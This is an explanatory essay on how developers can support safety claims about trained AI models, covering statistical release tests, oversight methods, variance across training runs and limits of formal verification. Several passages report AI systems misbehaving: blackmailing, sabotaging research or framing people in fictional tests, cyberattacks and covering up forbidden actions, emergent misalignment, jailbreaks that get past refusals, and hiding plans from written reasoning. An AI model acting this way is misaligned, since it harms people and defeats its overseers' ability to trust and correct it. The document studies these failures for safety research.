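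Debate assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by using a single system whose state its operators can save and restore. The checker asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the system can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. In an experiment with a simple image classifier standing in for the human judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for a computation that contained 67 million. The proof covers any system that the checker can fully rewind, however its developers trained it, so it needs no claim about convergence. It applies only to computations whose result would still hold if a small share of the judgements were wrong, and it fails if the system can store information where rewinding doesn't erase it.

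## Safety tests built into the training procedure

A convergence argument for RLHF or debate depends on evidence that training came close to an ideal. Developers don't need that evidence if they test every trained model on fresh data and release only the models that pass. Training and testing then form a single design method, and the test alone can support a claim about the models this method produces.

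In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general form for such claims. They call a training algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, including any random numbers the algorithm uses, and alg(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour against a limit the user sets, and a model counts as safe if g is zero or less. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of an unsafe model.

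Only the data set D is random in this condition. Thomas and colleagues stress that a finished model is either safe or unsafe, so it makes no sense to call it safe with probability 95%. The condition instead limits how often the method returns an unsafe model. With δ = 0.05, if someone collected many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would do so. The algorithm may also return "no solution found" instead of a model, which the condition counts as safe.

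The researchers explain on *AI Safety*, their University of Massachusetts group's website, why they allow this answer. A user may ask for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that can't all hold at once, or may want a strong guarantee from very little data. They settle for high probability because an algorithm that needed certainty could never act.

### Train, test, then release or refuse

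A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate model.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "no solution found".

One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. If the test gives m independent measurements, each between a and b, the bound is

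average + (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For measurements between 0 and 1, with m = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, this adds 0.017 to the average. Student's t-test usually adds less, for example 0.002 if the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1. But the t-test is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is usually just approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

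The algorithm releases an unsafe model only if the true value of g is above zero and the calculated upper bound is not. The bound must then be below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof does not depend on how the candidate was produced, so it covers any training code, including code that nobody understands.

The argument requires that the test data not be used in training. Suppose a developer used the same data to test ten models and to choose among them, and each test had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model. The chance of choosing an unsafe model could then be as high as 50%.

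Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms over many runs, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about runs. In one experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted how much insulin a simulated diabetic injected before meals, and a new policy counted as unsafe if it made low blood sugar more common. The algorithm never returned an unsafe policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often returned unsafe policies, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

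### A precedent in compilers

Software engineers faced a similar choice between proving a method and checking its outputs. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a translation mistake can invalidate what programmers have proved about the source code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. Leroy calls a compiler verified if it comes with a proof that any program it outputs behaves as the source code specifies. A compiler that always reports an error meets this definition but is useless, just as an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" is trivially Seldonian.

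Engineers can prove a compiler correct, or they can check each of its translations with a validator, a separate program proved to accept only correct translations. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler becomes a verified one if it reports an error whenever the validator rejects its output. Checking every output therefore supports a universal claim about the method. CompCert uses this approach for register allocation, which assigns a program's values to the processor's limited storage slots. *DeCompCert* (2026) notes that the allocator itself needs no proof.

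Checking is usually much less work than proving. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had an AI coding agent write three compiler optimisations both ways. The agent spent between 7.6 and 19.9 times as long on the proven versions, or about four times as long counting the time spent improving the shared checker. For the simplest optimisation, which removes code that can never run, the checked version took 18 minutes and the proven one almost six hours. The agent also chose slower algorithms for the proven versions because they were easier to reason about. However, each check took longer than the optimisation it checked.

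*Translation Certification for Smart Contracts* (2022) adds that checks are potentially easier to fit to an existing compiler and more likely to keep working when the compiler changes. These advantages matter even more for machine learning, where the training code changes constantly and nobody knows how to prove much about its results. A checker may reject a correct translation, but if it has been proven correct, it never accepts a wrong one. A statistical safety test, by contrast, sometimes accepts an unsafe model.

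### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harm. The cost model gives more harmful replies higher scores. In HC-RLHF, g is the average cost of a model's replies minus a tolerance τ, normally 0.

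During training, the algorithm maximises reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below τ, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the test. The test then scores the candidate's replies to prompts that were not used in training. Chittepu and colleagues set δ at 0.1 and reserved 4,000 prompts for the test, so the t-test bound is the average cost plus about 0.02 standard deviations.

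The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. One experiment checked the guarantee by running the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would suggest with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of runs return an unsafe model, which just meets the target. However, the resampled data sets overlap, so the runs were not fully independent. The test also never had an unsafe candidate to reject, so the experiment provides more evidence about the training than about the test.

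A second experiment with Llama3.2-3B compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five tolerances, with one run of each. HC-RLHF produced a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest tolerances, −9 and −12. However, the HC-RLHF algorithm as printed compares the bound on average cost with 0 instead of the tolerance τ. The proof therefore applies only to τ = 0, and at stricter tolerances the test would need to subtract τ from each score first.

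### Why most released models can be unsafe

The Seldonian condition limits how often a training run releases an unsafe model. A user, however, wants to know how likely a released model is to be unsafe, and that probability can be very different.

Suppose 99% of candidates are unsafe, and the test passes 5% of the unsafe ones and all of the safe ones. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 runs of this training process and of a better one that produces unsafe candidates only half the time.

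| | 99% of candidates unsafe | 50% of candidates unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models released | 495 | 250 |
| Safe models released | 100 | 5,000 |
| No solution found | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Runs that release an unsafe model | 4.95% | 2.5% |
| Released models that are unsafe | 83% | 4.8% |

Both processes satisfy the condition with δ = 0.05. In the first, the guarantee holds mainly because most runs release nothing, and "no solution found" counts as safe. A developer can't work out what share of released models are unsafe without knowing how often training produces unsafe candidates, which the proof leaves unspecified by design. Screening for a rare disease raises the same problem, since even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms.

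The 83% figure is close to a worst case for this test. The 5% false pass rate applies to models just over the limit, and the test catches clearly unsafe models much more often. The standard error is the typical error in the measured average. With a t-test, a model whose true g is two standard errors above the limit of zero passes about once in 7,500 tests. If all the unsafe candidates in the first process were that far over the limit, only about 1% of released models would be unsafe. More test data reduces the standard error, so the same model lies more standard errors above the limit and passes even less often. But the example also assumes that every safe model passes, when in practice many that are only just safe would fail.

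### Retraining until a model passes

A developer who gets "no solution found" will probably change the seed and try again. In the first process, each attempt has a 4.95% chance of releasing an unsafe model, a 1% chance of releasing a safe one and a 94.05% chance of releasing nothing. The chance of releasing an unsafe model rises to 9.6% with up to two attempts and 38% with up to ten. If the developer continues until a model passes, which takes about 17 attempts on average, the chance is 83%.

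Each attempt still satisfies the condition with δ = 0.05. But retraining until a model passes is a different design method, and it satisfies the condition only if δ is at least 0.83. With the second process, the same method would produce an unsafe model 4.8% of the time, so the danger depends on how often training goes wrong. A proven compiler validator never accepts a wrong translation, so retrying with one would be harmless.

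Developers can keep the original guarantee by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ equally among them. For ten attempts at an overall δ of 0.05, each test would use 0.005. With Hoeffding's inequality, each test would need about 1.8 times as much data for the same margin. Developers would also need new test data for each attempt, unless all they learned from a failed test was that the model had failed.

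Designers may also be tempted to relax the standard after a failure. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a similar test to select the recorded data from which an agent learns, and on some tasks the test never certifies a selection. Across nine tasks, rerunning the test with δ raised to 0.5 made one unsafe agent safe and one safe agent unsafe, and raised the average cost on five tasks. The paper concludes that the relaxed procedure has "the appearance of a test without its protection". Relaxing the limit on harm instead would keep a valid guarantee, though one that permits more harm.

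### What the test measures

Even a correctly run test covers only the quantity it measures, which in HC-RLHF comes from a learned cost model. Fresh prompts can't expose the cost model's mistakes, because the same model scores replies in both training and testing. If the candidate learns to give a kind of harmful reply that the cost model scores as harmless, it can give such replies to the test prompts and pass.

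Evidence suggests that such mistakes can be common. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the original Safe RLHF cost model largely fails a benchmark that tests whether a scorer responds to the meaning of a reply, while the paper's own cost model closely matches human verdicts. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model differently, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the Llama models' replies to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This supports the claim that HC-RLHF improves on Safe RLHF, but it doesn't show that either model is safe.

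The threshold is also hard to interpret. The comparisons used to train a cost model depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well. Safe RLHF adds terms to its training objective that raise the scores of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so an average cost below 0 has no fixed meaning until somebody checks which scores correspond to replies people find acceptable.

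Averages can hide rare but serious failures. If 97% of a model's replies have a cost of −5 and 3% have a cost of +50, the average is −3.35, which is below a limit of 0. The HC-RLHF models met the limit on average, but their own cost model rated between 1% and 3% of their replies as harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that a limit on expected cost is often inadequate where rare, severe harm matters. Its method tries to make costs above any given threshold less likely under the new model than under a reference model.

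A test can also bound how often violations occur. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing control policies, guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that a policy breaks its safety constraints, or earns less than a stated reward, in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. The Seldonian condition allows the same approach, since users can define g as the violation rate minus a limit. Strict limits need a lot of data. For example, a developer would need 2,995 randomly drawn tests with no violations to show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in at most 0.1% of situations, and no number of such tests would show that the model never breaks it.

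All these guarantees also assume that situations in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a model's replies have an average cost of −5 for ordinary requests and +20 for hostile ones. If 1% of the test prompts are hostile, the average is −4.75 and the model passes easily. If more than 20% of requests in use are hostile, the average is above 0, although the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and leave such shifts to future work. Some of the same researchers had already extended Seldonian algorithms to handle changes in the make-up of the population.

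### Regulating a model trained by someone else

A safety test can only accept or reject a model, whereas conformal policy control (Prinster et al.) can make an unsafe model usable by limiting how far its behaviour departs from that of an older, safe model. The method requires no access to the new model's training, so a company could apply it to a model that someone else trained.

Let π₀(a) and π(a) be the probabilities that the old and new models give to an action a in some situation. The regulated model chooses each action with probability proportional to

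min(π(a), β π₀(a)).

The regulated model can therefore favour an action more than the old model did, but only up to a limit set by β. Suppose the old model gives a forbidden reply 0.1% of the time and the new one gives it 10% of the time. With β = 9, the formula reduces the forbidden reply's weight from 0.1 to 0.009 and leaves the acceptable replies' weight at 0.9. After rescaling, the regulated model gives the forbidden reply 0.99% of the time. A program can implement this by drawing replies from the new model until it accepts one, rejecting each with a probability that depends on how likely the two models are to give it. The program doesn't have to be able to identify which replies are forbidden.

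The user states an acceptable average rate of harm, α, and the method chooses β from records of what the old model did and how often it caused harm. Since the probabilities under both models are known, the method can reweight these records to estimate how the regulated model would behave. It starts with a small β, which keeps the regulated model close to the old one, and raises it until a cautious estimate of the harm would exceed α. Searching upwards from small values helps limit the bias towards values of β that look safe only by chance.

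Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most α plus a term that is small if no single record has much influence on β. The proof requires a safe old model, a stable mix of situations and known action probabilities. It also uses exact weights for the records, which require too much computation, so the experiments approximated them.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without regulation, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Regulation kept this rate under control, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance that high might suit a laboratory that can discard failed designs, but it would probably suit few other uses.

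| | Seldonian algorithm | Conformal policy control |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most a share δ of runs release an unsafe model | Average harm is at most about α |
| If the evidence is too weak | Releases nothing | Stays close to the old model |
| What it needs | Test data that training hasn't used | A safe older model, and both models' action probabilities |

Neither guarantee implies the other. A Seldonian algorithm does not limit how harmful the unsafe models in the remaining share δ may be. Conformal policy control counts their harm towards the average, but it allows a few bad choices of β if the others cause little harm. Its guarantee covers every regulated model that developers deploy, so it avoids the difference between the share of runs and the share of released models, which produced the 83%. That advantage disappears if a developer repeats the calibration on new records until it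 permits a large β, because the calibrations that underestimate harm are the most likely to permit one.

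## Training many agents by the same recipe

A developer can't use a safety test to work out what share of the released models are unsafe without also knowing how often training goes wrong. The most direct way to find out is to repeat the training with different seeds and examine every agent it produces.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a share p of a method's agents are bad. The probability that k independent runs all produce good agents is (1 − p)ᵏ. If that happens, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is

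1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs, all of them good | Upper bound on the share of bad agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about ten runs, the bound is close to 3/k. If one run in ten produces a bad agent, the upper bound rises from 26% to 39%, so developers have to count the runs they abandoned or threw away as well as the ones they kept.

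The same formula applies to tests of a single agent, with tests in place of runs, so about 3,000 clean tests can put an upper bound of 0.1% on the agent's violation rate. But as evidence about the method, those tests count as only one good run, which doesn't rule out that 95% of the method's other agents are bad.

The best way to divide a fixed number of tests among agents depends on which faults a developer wants to find. In the earlier example, all of method A's agents break a rule in 1% of situations, while one in 100 of method B's agents always breaks it. Giving all 3,000 tests to one agent would almost certainly reveal A's fault but would have only a 1% chance of revealing B's. Giving ten tests to each of 300 agents would also almost certainly reveal A's fault, and would have a 95% chance of revealing B's. However, ten tests provide little evidence about any particular agent, and training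 300 agents usually costs far more than running 3,000 tests.

With enough agents and enough tests of each, a developer can make a claim about most of a method's agents. If 59 agents each pass 3,000 random tests, for a total of 177,000 tests, then with 95% confidence at most about 5.2% of the method's agents break the rule in more than 0.1% of situations. The figure is slightly above 5% because an agent that bad still has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

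These calculations assume that each run samples afresh everything the claim allows to vary. A company that fine-tunes one pretrained model from ten seeds has ten samples of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining. If all ten agents are good, the 26% bound applies to further fine-tunings of that model. For a claim about the whole method, including pretraining, the ten agents may provide little more evidence than a single run would.

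### Familiar cases and new ones

Models trained by the same recipe often perform similarly on ordinary tests but differently on unusual ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

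On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on examples designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swapped subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on most other kinds of example. The researchers suggest the same cause as D'Amour and colleagues, an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit the data about equally well.

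Some of the variation in ordinary test scores doesn't reflect real differences between agents. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the run that scored highest on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the second-half average by only 0.02 points. The runs had nearly the same true accuracy, and the best scores were mostly due to luck with particular images.

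So for average accuracy on familiar cases, one fully trained classifier can represent its method well. But Jordan found that runs really did differ in two cases, when training was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data. The second case matters more for safety, because principles such as "never help with a crime" have to hold in situations that training covered poorly.

### Differences in harmfulness and refusal

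Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers with safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment brought the total to 150 saved models. Each model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled.

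Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for every combination of model and data, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on the seed, though its size did. In the most extreme case, a Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, since even a single model's score changed when the researchers repeated the test. Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and it became much less harmful than the models trained on human answers. They concluded that the new content causes most of the harm. Comparing single runs would have given weaker support for that conclusion.

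Fraser's runs all began with models that others had pretrained. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied the pretraining as well. (A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals.) They took 25 data recipes, which are ways of selecting and mixing pretraining text, and used three models from each, all with a billion weights but pretrained from different seeds. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of several thousand harmful requests 20 times.

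The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later safety training for 19%. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%), but they suggest that a developer who repeats only the safety training would miss most of the variation among models trained by the same recipe, because 32 of the remaining 51 percentage points come from pretraining.

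The recipe had much less influence on *which* requests a model failed to refuse. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's failure rate on each request and correlated these rates between pairs of models, after correcting for the limited number of answers.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

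Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests. Models from different runs of one recipe were only slightly more alike than models from different recipes. Each of 75 models could be matched to the other model from its pretraining run by its pattern of failures. The automated judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. But when the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, models from the same pretraining run were again more alike.

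Repeating the seed didn't reproduce the model either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original starting weights and data order. Models built on these three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds of that recipe and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Hardware noise alone can change the result of training. So even when a developer publishes the code, data and seed, the method they describe can produce noticeably different agents.

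These results mean that if one model has a weakness, other fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model probably share it, while a model pretrained again on the same data may not. If a developer fixes the weaknesses that testers found and then pretrains a replacement, the testers will need to search again, because the replacement will probably have a different set of weaknesses.

### Comparing training methods

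When one training method scores better than another, the cause may be the method or a lucky seed. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two data recipes ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. Estimates of a recipe's failure rate from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

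The error bars that researchers usually report don't include this variation, because they reflect only the sampling of the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes on the untested assumption that a second run would give the same score. When the researchers changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

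Repeated runs sometimes show that an effect exists but not how large it is. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines a model with 27 billion weights that researchers trained three times, from different seeds, to respond in a particular style. A measure of stereotyped answers rose in every run, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. Testing one model twice changed the measure by only 0.013 points, so noise in the test explains little of that range. The paper reports the range instead of a single figure for the effect. The direction is also less certain than three matching results might suggest, because the bound for three runs allows up to 63% of seeds to behave differently.

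Larger effects are easier to separate from chance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's Claude models to behave well in ethical dilemmas. They tested models in fictional situations where an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across these three tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

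| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

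The drop from 22% to 15% is smaller than the nine-point difference that Fraser and colleagues found between two seeds, though they used other models and another test. Chance less plausibly explains the rates of 1% to 3%, because several variants of the better data reached them. Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the process that produced the advice data. The rate rose only to 2% without the step that improved the prompts, but it rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Related experiments like these are stronger evidence about a method than any one pair of models, even if nobody repeats each experiment exactly.

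One difference between the methods wasn't visible in the test scores alone. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not on a separate, broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. The advice data was quite unlike the tests, and the model trained on it did better on the broader audit as well. Good results on cases unlike the training data are stronger evidence for a method, because the developer can't train on every situation the model will meet.

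Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar idea, training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AI between pretraining and the final stages of training. The documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about the same.

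The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's later training used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's later training taught reasoning. The companies also used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the difference. A claim about a method therefore has to specify what training comes after the documents. "Trained on documents about well-behaved AI" is too vague, as is "trained with RLHF".

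The recipe also has to specify any training that came before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, and then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specs. A developer who described only the fine-tuning data would therefore fail to distinguish two different methods.

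In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The update also mentions serious misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that one kind of training carried over to several kinds of unfamiliar test, not that alignment training usually does. They say that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

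### Emergent misalignment

Training can also spread bad behaviour further than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. This complicates claims about methods, because a small and apparently limited change to the recipe can alter the agent's behaviour almost everywhere.

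Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals during each stage, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The first stage produced emergent misalignment, as expected. Just 40 examples of safe advice then sharply reduced it. The safe advice also seemed to protect the model during the second round of risky training, when it stayed well behaved.

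The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent immunity had depended on answer length. Repeating the original experiment with a hundred seeds would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same mismatched data. Repeated runs can show that a result is typical of a recipe, but finding out which part of the recipe causes it requires changing the parts one at a time.

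Some details matter less than this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on different kinds of narrow data. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model learned the narrow data more thoroughly, as measured by its training loss (its prediction error on that data). This complicates claims that one kind of data is more dangerous than another, since a higher learning rate can also make a model learn its data more thoroughly.

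Zhang and colleagues also looked for a learning-rate schedule that would let a model learn risky financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They tried five types of schedule, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No run learned the data at least as well as another while being clearly better aligned, and the apparent differences in alignment shrank as the researchers asked more test questions. For that model and data, a claim about emergent misalignment probably doesn't need to specify the schedule if it specifies how far the training went.

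In another of their experiments, they trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers made models broadly misaligned, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser extent. Developers therefore can't assume that data is safe to train on just because each answer in it looks good.

### Models trained only once

An obvious objection is that developers train a frontier model once, because pretraining is too expensive to repeat 59 times, let alone 299. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, at about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. At that rate, 59 runs would take 885,000 GPU-hours, and frontier models cost far more to train.

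A company with only one agent to deploy needs a claim about that agent, so it can reasonably spend its effort on examining it. But when the company replaces the agent, it has to start testing again unless it has evidence that its method reliably produces good agents.

Developers can also repeat only the later, cheaper stages of training. Running safety training ten separate times from the same pretrained model would show whether the safety training is reliable for that model. This may be enough if the developer will build all its products on that model, since Chang and colleagues found that models from one pretraining run behaved very much alike. It would not show how pretraining runs differ from each other.

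The most common substitute is to experiment on smaller models, and there is some evidence that the results carry over to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. The agents had chosen these methods by benchmark scores, so the methods might have improved only those scores, but they also worked on a held-out benchmark and in longer conversations. However, reaching a frontier model a hundred times as large as the experimental one would take about three successive 4.7-fold increases in size, and success after the first doesn't guarantee success after the next two.

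Larger models may also vary less from run to run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word-by-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Later, larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest never did. If this pattern extends to safety, experiments on small models would exaggerate how much frontier models depend on the seed. However, the predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, and harmful situations are probably more like rare words. Chang and colleagues found no clear trend with model size in refusals. The correlation between models from different pretraining runs of their main recipe was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at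 a billion.

Small models are least informative about behaviour that depends on abilities they lack. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a training method teaches models to keep certain plans out of their written reasoning. A small model that can't plan without writing the plan down would never show this fault, however many copies a developer trained. Kutasov and colleagues, who worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

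Successive releases of a frontier model are the closest thing to repeated training runs at full size. Anthropic has used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report improvements. But the data, the model and the rest of the training change between releases, so these are runs of related methods. Even if the method had stayed the same, five good models in a row would still be consistent with up to 45% of the method's agents being bad.

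## What can be proved about one finished agent

A company that trains and deploys a single frontier model would ideally have a proof that the model follows its principles, without needing further training runs or an argument about convergence. Model checking has produced such proofs for agents that follow explicit rules. Most of the theorems that people often cite as ruling out such proofs for trained networks are about a different question.

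### Rice's theorem

No checker that reads a program's code can report correctly, for every program, whether it will ever break a certain rule. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, breaks the rule if the checker reports "safe", and stops without doing anything if the checker reports "unsafe". Either report would be wrong. If the checker never finishes, the program never breaks the rule, and the checker has failed to report that the program is safe.

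In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property. This holds for any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Jilk (2016) applied this result to agents in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He represents a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories of inputs and actions, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always meets the standard.

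The theorem applies only to a checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time. If the checker may also answer "not proved", and the contrary program does nothing when it gets that answer, the program is harmless. The checker has then failed to recognise a safe program, but it has made no false statement. A proven compiler validator likewise errs only by rejecting correct translations.

Jilk acknowledges that the theorem also allows proofs about particular agents, and notes that an agent that never acts is easy to verify. He worries about the amount of work, because developers would have to redo the proof after every change to the agent's code. If the agent learns, the proof has to cover every history it could learn from.

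Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. Popular accounts often miss this. In early 2021 the press widely reported a paper that used the theorem to argue that nobody can ensure a superintelligent system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, pointed out by analogy that Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* asks whether Rice's theorem stops one agent from learning how another makes decisions by reading its code. It doesn't, because the agent needs a verdict on only one program, which may be easy to analyse.

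The 2021 paper also argued that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its operation, so proving it safe would mean proving all of them safe. CSER replied that engineers could design the system not to do this. That would be a serious restriction today, when coding agents write and run new programs all the time. A milder restriction may be enough for some principles. For example, if an agent can run any program, but only on a computer with no connection to a bank's payment system, engineers can try to prove, without analysing any of those programs, that the agent never makes a payment.

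### What applies to real networks

Rice's theorem covers only systems that can carry out computations of unlimited length. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a deployed language model has a fixed context window and limited numerical precision, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The relevant result for such models is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the general case, so some networks may still be easy to verify.

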